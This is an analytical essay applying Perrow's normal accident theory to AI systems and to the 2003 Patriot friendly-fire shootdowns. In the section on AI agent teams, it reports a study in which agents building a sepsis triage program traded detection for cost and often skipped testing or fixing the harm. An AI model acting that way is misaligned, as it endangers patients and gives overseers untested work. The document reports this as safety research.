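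Maas had called many AI applications tightly coupled five years earlier. The disagreement arises mostly because they had different systems in mind. Maas was thinking of trading programs and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues work on language technology, where a person usually reads a bad translation before it has any effect. Coupling depends on how someone uses a model, so plotting "AI" as a single point has the same fault as Perrow's plotting of a whole industry as one point.

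Part of their evidence for complexity is that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), is large and hard to understand. Like Maas, they treat opacity as if it were interactive complexity. Their argument from machine translation is better. Older translation programs worked in stages, and developers could check the result of each stage before passing it on. A single neural network has no such checkpoints, so an error can pass from input to output unnoticed.

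Bianchi and colleagues add two factors to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Far more people can download a model than can build a reactor, so accidents can start in far more places. AI is also incomplete, in that developers release it when it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both are good reasons to expect more accidents, but neither makes a system more prone to normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because availability increases the number of systems and incompleteness makes individual parts fail more often.

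Their examples are mostly component failures too. In one, a translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them," which led to a man's arrest. One part failed and people trusted it. They also write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, though Perrow said it was not a normal accident.

Their main practical proposal is to loosen the coupling in a car that the driver controls through a language model. The car would show a confirmation screen before it carried out an operation. This would work well for changing the destination but badly for braking, because a car on a highway travels about 60 meters in the two seconds a driver might need to read the screen and respond. Drivers would also get used to pressing "yes." Giving the language model no access to the brakes would be safer, and is the kind of remedy Leveson prefers.

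In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy avoid the problem of a single point by rating each thing that an AI system controls. They combine ratings for coupling and complexity into a level of accident risk, from low to catastrophic. They also ask how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how well people can observe it, how often they check, and how easily they can correct it. These questions are the most useful part of the framework, because a developer can answer them before anything goes wrong. The ratings are less reliable. Williams and Yampolskiy give the top risk level to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech, though the worst harm they list is to Microsoft's reputation. They put the greatest possible damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at about $200, but add a footnote about one that caught a sleeping woman's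 hair and had to be removed by paramedics. For systems with medium or higher risk, they recommend simplifying the system and adding central control, although they write earlier that centralization tightens coupling.

### Teams of AI agents

Since 2023, the reason Bianchi and colleagues gave for calling AI loosely coupled has weakened. Developers now combine models into teams of agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach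 95 percent at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The task therefore measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder wrote one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

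Srinivasan and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster but not Perrow. They attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage. The link was weaker on the news task.

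In Perrow's terms, the sepsis result is some evidence of interactive complexity, because each coder worked on one part while the harm appeared in the whole. It is not evidence of tight coupling, because the agents could have tested the program before it reached any patient, though they often didn't.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, although high reliability researchers admired a similar rule on aircraft carriers, where anyone who sees a problem is responsible for it until someone able to solve it takes over. Practices that work for sailors may not work for AI agents, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

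Other recent work classifies the ways agents can fail together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes poor coordination, such as a faulty handoff, from propagation, in which an error, a wrong belief or a malicious instruction passes from agent to agent. Propagation is close to what Perrow meant by coupling. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) assumes, as Perrow did, that systems with similar structures have similar risks. To place a team of agents on Perrow's chart, a developer would also have to measure how fast errors spread and determine whether anyone can stop them in time.

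AI therefore has no single place on the chart. A team of coding agents whose work waits for a person's review is complex but loosely coupled. If the same team can change a hospital's software without review, it is much more tightly coupled. As companies give agents more tools and freedom, more systems will probably move toward the corner of the chart where Perrow put nuclear plants, as Bianchi and colleagues predicted.

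### Three uses of Perrow from 2026

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite Perrow in *Unsafe at any AUC* for the idea that a system can fail even when all its parts work correctly. That idea is closer to Leveson's, and their main argument also goes against Perrow. They argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind Three Mile Island, *Challenger* and other disasters, and that organizations did not act. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Perrow's usual reply, that warnings stand out only in hindsight, doesn't work here because the bank had run the test itself.

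Vaughan called one such process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of safety rules because it has not yet caused a disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are going through it now, as each release without a catastrophe makes caution harder to defend. Their account of Three Mile Island stresses years of informal workarounds, and they describe it as complementary to Perrow's. Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different advice. If workarounds caused the accident, better management could have prevented it, whereas Perrow thought that better management could only make such accidents rarer. Barkett and colleagues want safety teams with the power to stop a release, and independent investigators who publish their findings. They studied three disasters but no organization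 that avoided one, and they accept that their cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use Perrow more cautiously. They take his theory as a basis for studying how organizations fail, but add that applying it to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions." Neither Hendrycks nor Bianchi and colleagues give such an account for a real system.

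Sienicki and Sienicki also explain why assessing systems separately can mislead. Expected losses add up even when systems depend on each other, so if two programs each have an expected loss of $1 million a year, the expected total is $2 million. But each estimate must already include the effect of the other program. If an error in one makes errors in the other more costly, estimates made in isolation will be too low. For the sepsis program, an account of the interactions would have to show which parts pass data to each other, who checks the combined result, and how long a doctor has to reverse a wrong discharge.

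## The Patriot shootdowns as a test of the theory

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system. Its radar finds incoming aircraft and missiles, a computer classifies them, and the battery fires missiles to destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery. Writers have cited these incidents both for and against normal accident theory. Investigators also published detailed findings, so the incidents are a better test of the theory than most of the AI examples above.

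A Patriot battery can work in manual mode, where a person must approve each shot, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless someone stops it. The batteries' main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for manual approval. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

### The three incidents

Late on March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent the aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" query and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), or under ten seconds, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years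 of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending aircraft could match them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

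Within two days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which knocked out the radar but hurt nobody.

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched the launchers to ready. On April 2, a false ballistic missile track, or "ghost track," appeared on the screens, probably because of interference between Patriot radars. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so they fired once the launchers were ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missiles locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

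Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Accounts often give the figure as three of 12, or 25 percent, because they also count the F-16's shot at the battery.

### Scharre's reading: normal accidents

Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the two shootdowns were normal accidents. In both, several human and technical failures combined, the crews could not tell that their screens were wrong, and they had very little time. An Army investigation criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question," which is automation bias. Maas uses the Patriot as his example of the same problem.

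Scharre admits that two of the failures behind the Tornado's loss, poor identification and automation bias, were preventable. He still calls the accident normal, because even very unlikely failures become inevitable with enough use. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the war, and about 60 Patriot units were monitoring the airspace.

This argument from exposure only weakly supports Perrow. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and a single faulty part could easily fail that often. The rare error still made up a large share of the shots because there were so many flights and only nine real missiles to shoot at.

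A detail in the British findings supports Scharre's argument more. He describes the computer's classification, the identification system and the human in the loop as three independent safeguards that failed together. But according to the Ministry of Defence, the computer treats a missing identification reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and a reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The crew relied on the computer. One fault in the aircraft therefore undermined all three safeguards, much as a common-mode failure would, through the kind of hidden dependence Perrow warned about.

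### Ding's reading: decisions made years earlier

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) offers a rival explanation, which he calls software development lifecycle theory. The American military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the software, and its future users test it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways: users get confusing controls, some weaknesses go undiscovered, and known weaknesses remain because it is too late to fix them.

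His clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed that crews would restart the computer regularly. Anyone who had used a Patriot in the field could have corrected that assumption.

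Ding cites Maas's 2018 paper as an example of normal accident reasoning about military AI, and Scharre as an example of such reasoning about the Patriot. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had explained with the older theories, so that his own theory would face a harder test. His method is process tracing, which means going through the documents and interviews for each case to see whether the steps that a theory predicts actually happened. He compares three sets of predictions:

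| | Normal accident theory | High reliability theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main actors** | Military units using the system | Military units using the system | Contractors and senior procurement officials |
| **Key decisions** | In design and in use | In use | In the first contract and specification |
| **Trigger** | New, unexpected interactions | Operators' mistakes that escalate | Predictable faults that nobody fixed |

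The first column is not quite fair to Perrow, who blamed the design of Three Mile Island and its manufacturer more than the people running it.

Ding traces the Patriot's problem to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernize the software. He stresses that poor identification of friendly aircraft was already a known problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it, since it had appeared in many training exercises.

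### Which incident fits which theory

Ding accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory best. Radar interference, the standby rule, automatic mode and the missiles' seekers were each easy to understand, but few people would have predicted how they would interact. The standby rule was also a safety measure, like the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. The ghost tracks were less surprising. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was with a Patriot unit during the war describes false missiles on the screens and a Raytheon representative running in to shout "Don't shoot!"

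The Tornado shootdown is better evidence for Ding, but not for the reason he emphasizes. He treats the identification problem as a defect in Raytheon's technology, but the Defense Science Board was criticizing the encrypted identification system and said the problem went beyond the Patriot. The Ministry of Defence found that the battery's equipment for this system was working and that the fault was in the British aircraft, so a better process at Raytheon would not have fixed it.

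By contrast, the computer's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles was a known hazard. Hawley writes that a series of tests had revealed it before the war, but software upgrades didn't fully fix it and operators' training didn't cover it. The result was foreseeable, which makes the Tornado shootdown look more like a component failure accident. But the hidden fault in the aircraft and the missing communications equipment also had to coincide with this problem, so the case is mixed.

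The F-16 incident is weak evidence for either theory. Pilots already knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them, so the danger was not new, but a pilot, not the Patriot's software, fired the mistaken shot.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, is one of Ding's main sources. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley blames the "irreversible waterfall," but he also blames poor training and calls incidents like the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. In a 1992 paper, he had described the dangers of relying on automation, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley thinks experts can predict well what kinds of errors will occur, but not when or how often.

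His history of automatic mode also counts against Ding's argument. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use this mode, partly because of early studies by Hawley and others. The Army came to rely on automatic mode after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. So experts had given good advice early enough, but the Army later stopped following it.

### The Vincennes, the McCain and Kabul

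Ding applies the same method to the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to work this out by comparing readings during combat. In another explanation, closer to Perrow's, Aegis may have given the airliner a new tracking number and its old number to a Navy plane that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number saw a descending aircraft. Ding replies that the designers should have included an alert for such changes. But earlier consultation would not have settled every design question, because Jaffe's managers had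 some good reasons to refuse his display, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators with information.

In 2017, the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Ding blames confusing touch-screen controls, which designers had introduced without consulting the Navy's usability experts, though investigators also found that the crew was exhausted and poorly trained. His fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, is a success. The Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house team that works closely with users. When the software had trouble handling the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is weak evidence about weapons, because it was a single 17-day operation and the software only planned flights.

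### Can anyone test the theory?

A defender of Perrow can say that the Tornado shootdown is irrelevant because an accident caused by a known, unrepaired fault isn't a normal accident. Perrow said much the same about Bhopal and Fukushima. This reply follows from his definitions, but a thorough investigation will nearly always find an earlier warning. If every warning disqualifies an accident, no accident can count against the theory, and very few can count for it. Scharre's version has the opposite problem. He counts preventable failures, including Fukushima and *Challenger*, as normal accidents, so almost any accident in a complex system would confirm the theory.

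The theory is better tested by comparing systems than by arguing over single accidents, because it predicts differences between systems. Researchers could rate many systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records, then compare those with similar management. The Army could run a more direct test in a simulator by showing crews the same misleading radar picture, giving some ten seconds to decide and others five minutes, and counting the friendly aircraft each group shot down. If the extra time made no difference, Perrow would be wrong about tight coupling, at least for this system.

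The evidence is less clear. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, which loosened the coupling. There were no more shootdowns, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so the Patriots never fired again in that campaign. Later, the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley reports that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent." Perrow would have expected this, but Hawley also found that the crews were badly trained for the test.

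Ding's theory is also hard to test. If the development process made a system complex and tightly coupled, he counts that as evidence for his own theory. Every weapon has a development process, so evidence for Perrow's theory can easily be counted as evidence for Ding's. All three accidents he studied involved software developed with the waterfall method, but so did the Patriot's nine engagements of real missiles. To show that the method raises the risk, he would need to compare accident rates for systems built with and without it. He acknowledges that the causes overlap, and that he used only American cases because he had access to the people and records.

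### Earlier user involvement or looser coupling

Ding's remedy is to involve users from the start. This would probably have helped most with the Tornado, because people who knew what weapons Iraq had could have asked for narrower criteria, as the British board later did. It would probably have helped less with the F/A-18, because the batteries were in an unusual formation along the road to Baghdad and the standby rule was less than two weeks old. Hawley warns against relying on users' opinions. The Army had long used questionnaires and interviews to evaluate the Patriot, but operators who are new to a function "don't know what they don't know." He wants tests that measure how well crews perform.

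Perrow's theory suggests loosening the coupling instead, and a delay before firing would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have lost their radar, and perhaps their lives, while they waited. Against ballistic missiles there is often no time to wait, and Hawley writes that the Air Force's approval rule in effect took the Patriot out of combat.

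The standby rule was meant to loosen the coupling. It failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, what "ready" would do in automatic mode. A trial of the new rule with real crews might have quickly revealed the danger. Extra time only helps people who understand the system, so the two remedies work better together.

### From written software to trained models

Ding thinks these lessons apply to AI because AI systems are also software, although he accepts that they differ from older programs in many ways. One difference is that nobody writes a trained model's rules. Engineers could have narrowed the Patriot's criteria by editing them, but with a trained classifier they would have to train it further on new examples and then check that nothing else had become worse. Early user involvement would still help, but users would contribute training examples and test cases, such as an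 aircraft coming in to land with broken identification equipment.

Decisions made long before deployment could matter even more. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley argues that the mode suited that task but not the crowded lower airspace where Patriots operate. An army that buys a general-purpose AI model takes a similar risk, because the developer may have made the main choices for other customers and uses.

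On the other hand, AI companies usually release a model, collect feedback and revise it, which is closer to Kessel Run's method than to waterfall development. This makes faults easier to correct but the system harder for crews to know. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system, and some of that experience would go out of date with every new version.
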